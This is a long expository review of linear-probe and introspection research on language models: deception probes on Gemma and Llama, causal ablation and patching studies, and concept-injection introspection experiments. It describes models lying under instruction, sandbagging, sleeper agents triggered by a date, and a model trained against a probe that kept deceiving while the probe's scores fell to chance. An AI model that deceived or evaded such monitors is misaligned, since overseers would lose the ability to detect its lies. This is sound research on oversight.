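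A text classifier is a fair baseline only if its input includes the text that could give the label away. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 models 1,000 factual questions, each once with a system prompt to answer honestly and once with a system prompt to answer falsely. Probes on the activations scored at least 0.998, while a word-count classifier on the text scored close to 0.5. The classifier presumably wasn't given the system prompts, because they differ between the two conditions and would have made them easy to separate. Its low score therefore probably doesn't rule out a textual explanation for the probes' scores.

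Kumar's data also allow a more direct test, because in 29 to 41 percent of the "deceptive" examples the model answered correctly despite the instruction, and so may not have lied at all. The probe on the 27-billion-parameter model scored 1.000 on examples with a confirmed lie and 0.998 on the others. Kumar concludes that the probe detects the deceptive prompt, whether or not a lie follows. It could be detecting an intention to deceive, or just a record of which instruction the model received.

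### Deception probes on new data

Deception probes are a demanding test because a developer would want one to catch lies that differ from its training examples. Kumar reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reached an AUROC of 0.999 with such a probe on Llama-3.3-70B. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* notes that the same group's logistic-regression probe scored 0.964 on a role-playing dataset.

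Three of that paper's five probes scored 1.000 on data like their training set, and four scored above 0.95 on a new dataset called AI Liar, but none scored above 0.706 on role-playing. In the training set and AI Liar, honest and deceptive examples contain the same answer and differ only in the system prompt. In the role-playing data, the answer itself is deceptive. The probes therefore transferred well to new examples of the contrast they were trained on, but poorly to a different one.

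The paper suggests that Apollo's probe may have done better because its model was larger. Kumar's results make size look doubtful as a general explanation. He used three datasets of 2,000 examples each: the factual questions with instructed lies, conversations in which the model plays a deceptive character, and cases in which its answer contradicts a separate estimate of its belief. He trained a probe on each and tested it on all three. These are the AUROCs for Gemma 3 27B:

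| Training data | Test: instructed lies | Test: role-play | Test: contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

In the much smaller 4B model, the role-play probe scored 0.854 on contradicted beliefs, compared with 0.222 here. The value of 0.147 means the probe ranks the examples almost backwards. Reversing its output would give 0.853, but a developer would need labelled examples of the new kind of deception to know to do this. Retraining the probe at the best layer for the new dataset didn't help.

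Kumar concludes that deception doesn't lie along a single direction, and the table supports this, because a probe that had found such a direction should have worked on all three datasets. He also cites the AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80 that the largest direction of variation in the activations gives on instructed lies. This is weaker evidence, because the direction in which activations vary most doesn't have to be the one related to deception, and the logistic-regression probe also uses a single direction, yet its score is near-perfect.

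However, probes on the 27B model fell to chance when the models answered in a different style, such as that of a pirate or Shakespeare. Kumar then added four styles to the training data and tested on four others. The average AUROC was 0.983 for the 27B model and 0.979 for the 4B model. The original probes therefore failed because their training data were too narrow, though the added data covered only new styles, not new kinds of lie.

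All of Kumar's datasets use prompts to make the model deceive. It is less clear whether probes transfer to models that deceive without being told to. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a study in which probes trained on instructed lies worked on one such model but failed on another, whose reasoning diverged from its final answer. Kumar also cites work in which training a model against a probe reduced the probe's scores to chance, while the model continued to produce deceptive outputs.

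New datasets often differ from the old one in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why a probe fails. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) changed one thing at a time. They paired each of 500 medical exam questions with a correct and a wrong answer. A language model then rewrote every pair as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and a casual message. They trained probes for correctness on the textbook version, in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Changing the style lowered the AUROC by about 0.10 on average, while moving to new medical specialties lowered it by only 0.03. Switching to two other collections of exam questions lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21. The researchers also rewrote questions from the harder collection in the original format, and found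 that the format difference didn't explain the loss. They conclude that the probes partly depended on how each dataset was built.

### Why low accuracy doesn't show that information is absent

A probe may fail on new data even though the information it was trained to detect is still in the model's activations. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested this by training fresh probes on the new data. The original deception probe scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tasks and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The fresh probes scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, even though they could use only 100 directions in activation space. The information was linearly recoverable on all three tasks, but the original probe's weights pointed in the wrong direction.

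Even a fresh probe can fail if the information isn't in a linear format. Suppose that a concept is present when exactly one of two numbers is 1. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) count as "present", and (0, 0) and (1, 1) as "absent". Both groups have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), so the difference of means is zero. No linear probe can classify more than three of the four correctly, but a small nonlinear network can classify all four, so researchers can check for this problem by training one as well. In both Kumar's and Mishra and colleagues' experiments, the nonlinear network did almost no better than the linear probe, which suggests that the relevant information was in a linear format.

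The information may also be at another layer or token position, or the probe may have had too few examples to find it. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as a fixed vector for the same word. Yet Pimentel and colleagues' estimates were slightly lower for BERT than for fastText's fixed vectors in six of the eleven languages. They attribute this to training their probes on finite data.

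A failed probe can even do worse than a classifier with no access to the model's activations. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether a model choosing a path in a simple symbolic environment encodes where the paths it doesn't choose would lead. The probe got both members of a pair right in 2.0 percent of cases, while a baseline using only the text and the model's choice did so in 19.5 percent. Since the model had computed its activations from that text, the low score is weak evidence about what they contained. Sion concludes that a failed test supports conclusions only about what that method could detect in the cases examined.

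A probe's failure is more informative when a positive control shows that the same method can find something known to be present. In a later experiment by Sion, the positive controls passed, but the probe was right only 52.1 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. Sion still doesn't infer that the model lacked the information. Concept injection is a convenient positive control because the researcher can increase the injection strength until the probe succeeds. If the probe then fails at a lower strength, she at least knows that the layer, position and training procedure can work.

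A probe's accuracy on enough new examples is a lower bound on how well the researcher's labels can be recovered from the activations. When those labels coincide with a swear word, a question format or a system prompt, even perfect accuracy doesn't establish how much information the activations contain about the concept itself.

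## Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe can recover information that has no effect on what a model does. For a minimal example, take a network whose first layer turns a text into two numbers. The number x measures how formal the text is, and b is 1 if the text mentions bread and 0 if it doesn't. The second layer computes the output:

output = 2x + 0·b

A linear probe with weights (0, 1) detects bread perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. But the network's output would be the same if b were 0, 1 or 1,000, because the network gives b a weight of zero when computing its output. Changing that weight to 3 would make the output depend heavily on bread, but it wouldn't change the activations or the accuracy of any probe on them. Probe accuracy therefore can't distinguish a network that uses the information from one that doesn't. To find out whether the network makes causal use of b, a researcher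 has to change b and check whether the output changes.

Trained language models rarely have weights of exactly zero, but they probably still carry decodable information that has little effect on their output. Information stays in the residual stream unless a layer cancels it, so a concept can remain decodable long after the model has finished using it. To allow for this, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) selects the layer where the probe's average score for the concept rises most steeply, rather than the layer with the most accurate probe. A steep rise suggests that the model is building the concept at that layer and not just carrying it forward.

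### Removing a property from BERT

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) found that probes could read linguistic properties from models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, even when that task didn't require those properties. In synthetic tasks, probes read some properties with accuracy well above chance even when those properties were random noise in the data. But a model may still use a property it doesn't need, so these results don't show which properties affect its output.

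Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing properties from BERT's activations and measuring how well it could still predict words. The basic operation is a projection. For an activation h and a probe with weights w, it computes

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

This subtracts the part of h that lies along w, so the probe's weighted sum becomes zero for every activation. One projection is often not enough, because a new probe may find the same property along other directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a probe, projected out its directions, and repeated this on what was left until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

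Removing any part of an activation can do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly. The table gives all accuracies in percent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
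| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Part of speech matters for word prediction, since removing information about it does much more damage than removing random directions. The starts and ends of phrases are also easy to decode, but removing that information does no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removing a property, although six is too few to measure a correlation well.

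Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important, but the evidence for that is weaker. Erasing them meant removing 738 directions from BERT activations that have only 768 numbers, which left very little, and removing random directions instead was almost as harmful.

The result for phrases also has two limits. Elazar and colleagues intervened just before BERT's word-prediction layer, and they suggest that an earlier layer may already have used the phrase boundaries. BERT could also see the words it was predicting. When the researchers hid those words, as in BERT's training, its accuracy was 57.7 percent. Removing information about where phrases end lowered this to 56.2 percent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3 percent, so BERT may use that information slightly.

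Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček (2023), in *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, came to a similar conclusion about subject-verb agreement. They found that existing probing metrics couldn't determine which words' representations contained the information the model used.

### What each kind of intervention leaves open

Ablation removes part of an activation. If the output changes, the model depends on something in the removed part, but not necessarily on the concept the probe was trained to detect. Suppose that, in the first network above, the training texts about bread also tend to be formal. A regularised probe might then put some weight on x and learn the weights (0.5, 1). Projecting this direction out of the activation (1, 1) leaves (0.4, −0.2), and the output falls from 2 to 0.8. The whole drop comes from the change in x, even though the ablation makes the network seem to use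 bread.

If the output stays the same after a feature is removed, that isn't conclusive either. Suppose a network stores two copies of the bread feature, b₁ and b₂, and answers "yes" when their sum exceeds 0.5. Both are 1 for a text about bread. Removing either one leaves a sum of 1, so the answer is still "yes", and a researcher who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. In a large model, another component can also compensate for the missing information. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that unchanged performance doesn't show that information is unused.

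Ablation can also fail because it removes too little. If information is spread over several directions, removing one may have little effect even though the model relies on the information. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) examines how models choose between "a" and "an", which depends on sound, not spelling ("an hour" but "a university"). It looks for a direction that represents the sound, then tests separately whether the information is concentrated in that direction and whether the model uses it.

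Activation patching replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another run. Suppose the model processes one text with the concept, giving the activation h₁, and another without it, giving h₂. A researcher can transfer only the part along the probe's direction:

h₂ + ((h₁ − h₂)·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the second output moves towards the first, the transferred part is enough to influence the output in that context. Patching uses a value the model produced, though its combination with the rest of h₂ may still be unusual. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) combines this kind of swap with ablation. It asks a model whether one thing causes another, then asks the same question with the two reversed, and compares the probe's output with the model's yes-or-no answer on the same run.

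The result of patching depends on where the researcher patches. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) studies models that name the emotion in a voice recording. It distinguishes between emotion information inside the part of the activation the model reads its answer from and emotion information outside that part. Replacing the outside information affected the answer much less than replacing the inside information. But in one model, Qwen2-Audio, the outside information had its greatest effect in the middle layers, so a test near the output would have underestimated that effect.

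Steering, which includes concept injection, shows whether adding a direction to the activation can change the output, but not whether the model normally uses that direction. Suppose the bread network has a third number, c, which is 0 for every ordinary text and has a weight of 5 in the second layer. Adding 1 to c raises the output by 5, even though c never affects the output on ordinary text. A strong steering vector may likewise push a language model's activations into a range they never normally reach. So if an injected bread vector changes what a model reports about itself, that doesn't establish that the model uses its bread direction when its activations are unaltered.

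### Features that affect the probe and features that affect the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke one probe's direction into smaller parts and tested which of them affect the model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements to judge as true or false and told it to answer incorrectly. A linear probe on layer 20 distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

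They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to decompose the activations. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, the probe's score is approximately the sum of all the features' contributions:

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways. One used the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe. The other used gradients to estimate how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though that is more than the 2 or so expected by chance.

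They then ablated equal numbers of features that ranked highly on both lists (shared features), features that ranked highly only for the probe (probe-only features), and random features. Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13 percent of the model's answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27 percent. Ablating probe-only features flipped 6 percent, and ablating random features flipped 1 percent. Yet ablating probe-only features changed the probe's score about five times as much as ablating shared ones. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips weren't a sign that it had stopped working.

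The difference is smaller in a stricter test. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and measured flips on the other half, shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers, probe-only features 8.5 percent and random features 1.0 percent. Probe-only features therefore do affect the answers, but less than shared features do.

The flips also didn't make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. The shared features seem to push the model towards answering "True", whether or not that is correct.

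The study covers one model, one layer and one main probe. Tiwari and colleagues left out logistic regression because the features it weights most depend strongly on regularisation. Its training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 percent at every setting they tried. But when they compared the top 30 features of the unregularised probe with those of the most strongly regularised one, only 7 percent of all the features on either list were on both. So there may be no single answer to which features a probe uses, let alone whether the model uses them too.

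### Separate routes to a probe's score and the next token

Palit and colleagues studied how the model computes the information a probe detects. A model might correctly continue a report that quotes a toxic message with the word "removed". It may represent the toxicity internally, but it doesn't have to express it in the next word.

Palit and colleagues traced such computations with a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates the outputs of the model's MLP layers with sparse features. These features can be used to build an attribution graph, which shows how much each feature contributes to a chosen result, usually the score of the next token. Palit and colleagues also built graphs for the score of a linear probe, then ablated the features that appeared in only one of the two graphs or in both.

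The table shows the probe's average score in Gemma-2-2B after each ablation and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the model's next token changed.

| Concept | No ablation | Features only in the probe graph | Features only in the token graph | Features in both graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
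| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

For toxicity and sentiment, ablating the features found only in the probe graph greatly lowers the probe's score without changing any next tokens. Ablating the features found only in the other graph changes every next token but barely affects the score. Reasoning shows a similar pattern, but it is harder to interpret because the probe's score was negative on all the test prompts. The pattern is weakest for truthfulness, where ablating the features found only in the probe graph still changed a quarter of the next tokens.

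The features behind the probe's score and those behind generation seem to be partly separate, with substantial overlap. In Palit and colleagues' toxicity graphs, about 190 features appeared only in the probe graph and 166 appeared in both, so 47 percent of the probe graph's features were also in the token graph. Across the four concepts, this share ranges from 46 to 60 percent. These counts don't support Palit and colleagues' description of the two sets as "largely non-overlapping". The shared features also had large effects on both the probe's score and the next token.

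The experiment also measures only the effect on the next token. A toxicity feature that doesn't affect the next token could still affect a later one, or whether the model refuses a request. Since Palit and colleagues didn't ablate random features for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the measured effect comes from removing hundreds of features at once.

Repeating the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B gave similar results for toxicity, but the truthfulness probe was only 55 percent accurate, so its ablations are weak evidence of how the model handles truth.

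### A correct answer in the activations and a wrong one in the output

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a probe gives the right answer and the model doesn't. A typical prompt sets KEY1 to "apple", continues with 256 tokens of filler, sets KEY2 to "banana", adds more filler and asks for the value of KEY1. The filler contains the wrong word several times. Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly in 20 percent of trials. In 64 percent of its errors, it chose another word from a set of about 50 candidates.

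On those errors, a linear probe on the final-layer activation at the point of answering recovered the correct word with an accuracy of 0.739, compared with about 0.02 for guessing. The activation therefore contained the correct word in a linear format. The model's output layer is also essentially a linear reader of this activation, but its weights gave a different word a higher score. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on trials of this task, while the output layer has to work for all text.

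The probe's accuracy of 0.739 is the highest of four results. With 512 tokens of filler, its accuracy fell to 0.390. In a harder task, where the prompt gives the same key several values and asks for the first, its accuracy was 0.354 and 0.124 at the two filler lengths. These three lower accuracies are well above chance, but the probe failed too in most of these trials.

Karim and colleagues express the gap between available and used information as a ratio:

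routing efficiency = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

Here I is mutual information, V is the correct answer, H is the activation and Y is the candidate the model prefers. A ratio of 1 means none of the activation's information about the answer is lost on the way to the output. In the easiest setting, they estimate that the model uses at least 0.45 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while the probe's accuracy corresponds to roughly 2.32 nats. They treat the second figure as a rough guide because it comes only from trials with errors. The first is a minimum, so the two figures don't establish the size of the gap.

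Karim and colleagues describe the correct answer as "present but not used", but a wrong answer only shows that the information wasn't decisive. Suppose "apple" scores 3 without the information and 6 with it, while "banana" scores 7. The model would answer "banana" even though the information had raised the score for "apple". Ablating the probe's direction and measuring the score for "apple" would help show whether the model used the information, but they didn't run that test.

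Karim and colleagues used patching to find which components contribute to the errors. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the filler and copied the output of one component at a time from a run with random filler into a run with the misleading filler. They measured how much of the correct word's lost advantage over the wrong word this restored. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the attention part of layer 33 restored 18 percent, while the MLP part of the last layer made the loss 20 percent worse. They conclude that late attention layers help to retrieve the correct word and late MLP layers work against it. The evidence about the MLP layers is mixed, because in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the last MLP restored 7 percent.

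### When a probe's direction does control behaviour

Many probe directions affect what a model does. Barez and colleagues credit Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) with first showing that a trained probe can steer a model. Saurez and colleagues cite later work that used probe directions to steer language models.

Despite its title, *Decodability is Not Causality* contains some of the clearest evidence of this kind. When Tiwari and colleagues projected out the whole probe direction, 18.1 percent of the model's answers flipped, compared with less than 1 percent when they ablated 16 random features. They also ablated the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score, which depends on a feature's strength as well as its alignment with the probe. This flipped 17.6 percent of answers, nearly three times as many as ablating the 16 most closely aligned features. Their negative result is therefore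 about judging a feature's importance from the probe's weights alone.

The effect of steering also depends on how the probe was trained. Palit and colleagues used the difference of means because earlier work had found that its directions affect outputs more than those from logistic regression. One likely reason is that an accurate probe's weights partly serve to cancel out other concepts, like the −0.75 in the earlier "cat" probe. Adding that probe's weights to an activation would strengthen the cat concept but also weaken happiness. So if steering along a probe's weights fails, the model may still use the concept, but along a somewhat different direction.

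A probe can be useful as an alarm even if the model never uses the direction the probe reads. Barez and colleagues describe a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024 in the prompt, sets off harmful behaviour. The researchers computed a direction from simple contrasts, such as "yes" versus "no" answers to a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous. This direction identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to compute it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

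A model can report a concept based on its activations only if the concept's presence there affects the words it produces. A probe doesn't require that effect, so it may detect an injected concept that the model doesn't report.

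## How do introspection studies measure what a model notices?

Most introspection studies change a model's activations, ask the model about the change, and score its answer. Lindsey published the standard version in 2025, using nine of Anthropic's Claude models. Other researchers have since repeated it on open-weight models. They have also added controls, because a model may correctly report a change without having noticed anything.

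### The concept-injection experiment

Lindsey used the procedure described earlier for "bread" on 50 randomly selected words. He also told the model that some trials contain an injection and others are controls, and asked what any injected thought was about. On injection trials, he added the vector starting at the line break before "Trial 1" and continuing to the end of the model's answer. On control trials, he added nothing.

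Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the answers. An answer on an injected run is a success only if it

- claims to detect an injected thought
- names the right concept
- makes the claim before it mentions the concept
- is coherent, without garbled text or hallucinations.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of injected runs at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. A typical setting gives a lower rate. The production models gave no false positives in 100 control trials. That result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3 percent, which is far too low to explain the 20 percent.

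The score is stricter on injected runs than on control runs. If the model detects an injection of "bread" but calls it "apple", the run counts as a failure, whereas any claim of detection on a control run counts as a false positive. The 20 percent figure therefore probably understates how often the models detected an injection.

The results depend on the strength of the injection and the wording of the question. When the injection is weak, the model usually denies noticing anything. When it is very strong, the model writes about the concept instead of answering. With a strong "vegetables" vector, for example, it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

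The vector doesn't need to represent a known concept. Random vectors also led to reports of an injection, though in only 9 of 100 trials and at four times the usual strength.

### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy means that the description is true. This excludes a model that claims knowledge it doesn't have, or wrongly describes how it did a calculation.
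- Grounding, described earlier, excludes true statements that the model merely learned in training, because they wouldn't change with the state.
- Internality means that the state's influence on the description doesn't pass through text the model has already written. This excludes a model that recognises its obsession with a concept by reading its last few sentences.
- Metacognitive representation means that the model registers internally that it is in the state before it reports it. This excludes a model that begins "I am thinking about" and continues with "love" only because an injected vector makes that word likely.

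The experiment addresses the first three fairly directly. The judge checks whether the model names the right concept, the comparison with control runs tests whether the answer depends on the injection, and the rule about order limits what the model could have learned from its own words.

Lindsey acknowledges that he doesn't demonstrate metacognitive representation directly. He infers it from the model's answers when asked whether it detects an injected thought. A vector for "love" can easily make the model say "love", but there is no obvious reason it would make the model say "yes, I detect an injected thought". Lindsey argues that for the vector to lead to that answer, the model must represent something about its state, even if only that the state is unusual. The strength of this argument depends on how well the controls rule out other ways the model could arrive at "yes".

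### Scoring detection and identification separately

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* splits the score into parts. A judge model records separately whether each answer claims to notice something unusual and whether it names the right concept. Besides detection and false-positive rates, the researchers report an introspection rate, which is the share of injected runs with both a claim and the right concept:

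introspection rate = P(detect and identify | injection)

At a fairly low injection strength, Gemma-3-27B had a detection rate of 10.8 percent and an introspection rate of 4.6 percent, with no false positives. So when the model detected an injection, it named the right concept a little less than half the time.

The forced identification rate measures only whether the model names the concept. This is weak evidence of noticing, because the added vector can by itself make the model likely to say the corresponding word. The researchers' circuit analysis also supports scoring detection and identification separately. Detection depended mainly on MLP layers about 70 percent of the way through the model, while identification relied on largely different mechanisms in later layers.

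The detection rate also depends on how readily the model reports a detection. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. The new rates give a d′, a measure of sensitivity, of about 1.8. The original model would have had the same d′ if its true false-positive rate was about 0.1 percent, and a limited number of control runs could easily show no false positives at that rate. The change may therefore have made the model report detections more readily without making it more sensitive.

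Training also affects both rates. The researchers tested released versions of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, from successive stages of its training. After training on example answers, the model claimed detections 11.5 percentage points less often on injected runs than on control runs. After the next stage, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, it claimed them 9.8 points more often on injected runs than on control runs, and its false positive rate had fallen to about zero.

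### Noticing an injection without knowing the concept

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected 4 to 54 percent of injections but identified only 1 to 14 percent. Llama detected 4 to 32 percent and identified 1 to 13 percent. These percentages exclude incoherent answers, which were common at high strengths and late layers. Neither model gave a false positive, but there were only 30 control runs for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

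The wrong guesses were mostly unrelated to the injected concept. Of the 4,733 times that Qwen claimed a detection and named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 3,542 times, or 75 percent. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 percent. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's guesses were more concrete and more positive than the injected concepts. If the model had partial access to the content, one would expect near misses, such as "mathematics" when the injected concept was "algorithms". But the grader had instructions to accept related concepts as correct, so some near misses would have counted as successes.

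Two further experiments suggest that detection and identification work separately. In the first, the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at later layers. The second experiment measured how many words into the answer each guess appeared. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, while correct ones took about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 for injections at layer 35. Both results fit the researchers' explanation that the model first detects an anomaly, and then names the right concept only if continued steering pushes it towards that word.

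"Content-agnostic" describes what the model can report about the injection, but the choice of concept still affects whether the model notices anything. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a classifier trained on the concept vectors predicted which of 500 concepts Gemma would detect relatively often, with 76 percent balanced accuracy.

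### A general push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. To test for this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". It didn't say "yes" more often.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found the opposite in a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the score (logit) the model gives to "YES" minus the score it gives to "NO", and how much an injection changes that difference:

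shift = (YES − NO with injection) − (YES − NO without injection)

At the first layer and the highest strength, injecting a concept shifted the model's answer towards "yes" by 3.19 when the question was about an injected thought. Counting every shift towards "yes" as a detection gave the model an accuracy of 97.3 percent. But the same injections produced a shift of 3.22 on factual questions whose answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. At later layers, both shifts were slightly towards "no". The apparent detections therefore reflected a shift that did not depend on the question.

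These results also point to a possible weakness in controls that count answers. Llama's average difference without an injection was −3.96, so a shift of +3.19 left it at −0.77, still on the "NO" side. The same shift would not change the answer to a control question that started at −10, and an experimenter who only counted answers would miss it. Finding no extra "yes" answers to unrelated questions is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, unless those questions start about as close to "yes" as the detection question.

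*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* partly answers this objection for large models by applying the logit lens to unrelated questions. In Qwen and Llama 405B, injection generally made "yes" less likely relative to "no" on these questions, at most layers. But in runs where the models denied having an injected thought, injection often multiplied the ratio of "yes" to "no" on the detection question by 10 to 1,000 in the middle layers. So the simple version of the objection seems to fail for these two models.

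Controls that resembled the detection question more closely revealed a bias toward answering "yes." The researchers told Qwen that on half the trials they would give it the feeling of having hands. With a strong injection at layer 30, it claimed to feel hands 29 percent of the time. It also answered "yes" 16 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Both rates were lower than its detection rate at that layer, but they suggest that some of its detections came from a readiness to affirm odd claims.

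The researchers also gave Qwen a transcript of another model in the experiment and asked whether that model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" about as often as it did about itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. At some early layers it answered "yes" much more often about itself, which the researchers interpreted as evidence of direct access in an earlier version of the paper. But Qwen also answered "yes" less often about itself when that prompt was as long as the one about the other model, and the researchers have since lost confidence in their interpretation.

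Some concept vectors may also happen to point along a direction that makes the model more likely to answer "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested this using the direction of the average difference between the vectors Gemma detected often and those it detected rarely. For the often-detected vectors, replacing the part along this direction with that of a rarely detected vector lowered the detection rate from 66 to 39 percent. Replacing everything except that part lowered it to 44 percent, so the direction matters but doesn't fully explain why Gemma detects these vectors more often.

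The researchers also took pairs of often-detected concepts, A and B, and injected the difference A − B and its opposite, B − A. Gemma detected both in 23 percent of pairs. A fixed direction that promotes "yes" can't explain this, because if one vector pushed the model toward "yes", the other would push it away. These tests are evidence against a simple linear bias, but they don't rule out a general sensitivity to unusual activations.

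### Tasks that a bias towards "yes" can't solve

Hahami and colleagues also designed two tasks without a yes-or-no answer. In the localisation task, they inject a vector into one of ten sentences and ask the model for that sentence's number. In the comparison task, they inject the same vector into two sentences at different strengths, ask which injection is stronger, then swap the strengths and ask again. A general push towards "yes" doesn't help with either task, and moving the injection between sentences cancels out any preference for a particular number.

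Llama-3.1-8B located the injection with up to 88 percent accuracy (chance is 10 percent) and compared strengths with up to 83 percent accuracy (chance is 50 percent). These are the best results from many settings, all with injections in early layers. With injections after roughly layer 10, accuracy in both tasks was close to chance. The model could therefore use information about where an injection was, even though it had shown no sign of detection beyond a general shift.

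It is less clear whether success on this task amounts to noticing. The prompt states that one sentence contains an injected thought, so the model only has to identify which one. If an unusual activation attracts more attention from later positions, the model could copy that sentence's number without representing that someone altered its state. Success would meet the grounding criterion but not necessarily the criterion of metacognitive representation.

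In a follow-up study, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained small models on the localisation task. A model with one billion parameters improved from 9.6 to 60.6 percent, averaged over layers and strengths. They also report that it improved from 30.2 to 52.2 percent on the comparison task, which they hadn't trained it on. However, guessing gives 50 percent on that task, and the 52.2 comes from a different version of the training than the 60.6. That version's best single setting did reach 100 percent. All three researchers also worked on *Detecting the Disturbance*, so this study isn't an independent check on the earlier results.

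### Causal bypassing

Morris and Plunkett (2025) describe a wider version of the problem, which they call "causal bypassing". An intervention creates an internal state and also leads to a correct report of it, but the report doesn't depend on the state. Tests that ask the model to name the concept are especially vulnerable, because adding a bread vector directly raises the probability of the word "bread".

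Bypassing could also affect detection. Suppose the bread vector makes the model plan an answer that mentions bread. In a conversation about injected thoughts, the easiest way to bring up bread is to say "yes" and then describe the thought. That "yes" would come before the word "bread", so it would satisfy the rule about order even though the model had never detected the injection.

Lindsey tested this by also telling the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread even after answering "no". Opus 4.1 still detected 18 percent of injections in 50 trials, close to the original 20 percent. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* repeated this control and added a prompt that rewards detection but penalises mentioning any concept. Detection remained moderate, with no false positives. These controls make it unlikely that the models say "yes" just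 so they can mention the concept. They don't exclude other forms of bypassing, because a vector could still affect the answer in ways nobody has thought to test.

### Reading one's own output

A model can also infer from what it has just written that a concept was injected. In one run with a late-layer injection of "amphitheaters", the model denied any injected thought, then wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to "yes". Lindsey doesn't count such answers as successes, because the model could have learned of the injection by reading the word in its own output.

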